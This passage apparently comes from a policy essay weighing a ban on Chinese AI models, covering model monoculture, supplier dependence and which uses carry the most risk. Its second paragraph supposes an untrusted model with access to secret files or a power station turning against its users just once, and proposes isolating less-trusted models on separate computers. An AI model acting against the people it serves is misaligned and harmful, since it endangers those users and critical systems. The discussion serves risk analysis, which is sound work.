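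A ban's effect on diversity would depend on what replaced the Chinese models. If all companies moved to the most popular American model, they would remove one security risk but create a larger monoculture. Several good American open models would preserve more architectural diversity, and companies could still run them without a supplier's permission. But new models and updates would all come from developers under one government.

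A ban seems to make most sense where a single failure is enough to cause harm. A model that can open secret files or control a power station could do harm by acting against its users just once, so adding a model that people do not trust makes the system less safe. A backup that translates public documents while the usual service is down carries much less risk. Even an imperfect model could be useful for this, provided it runs on separate computers and has no access to anything else.
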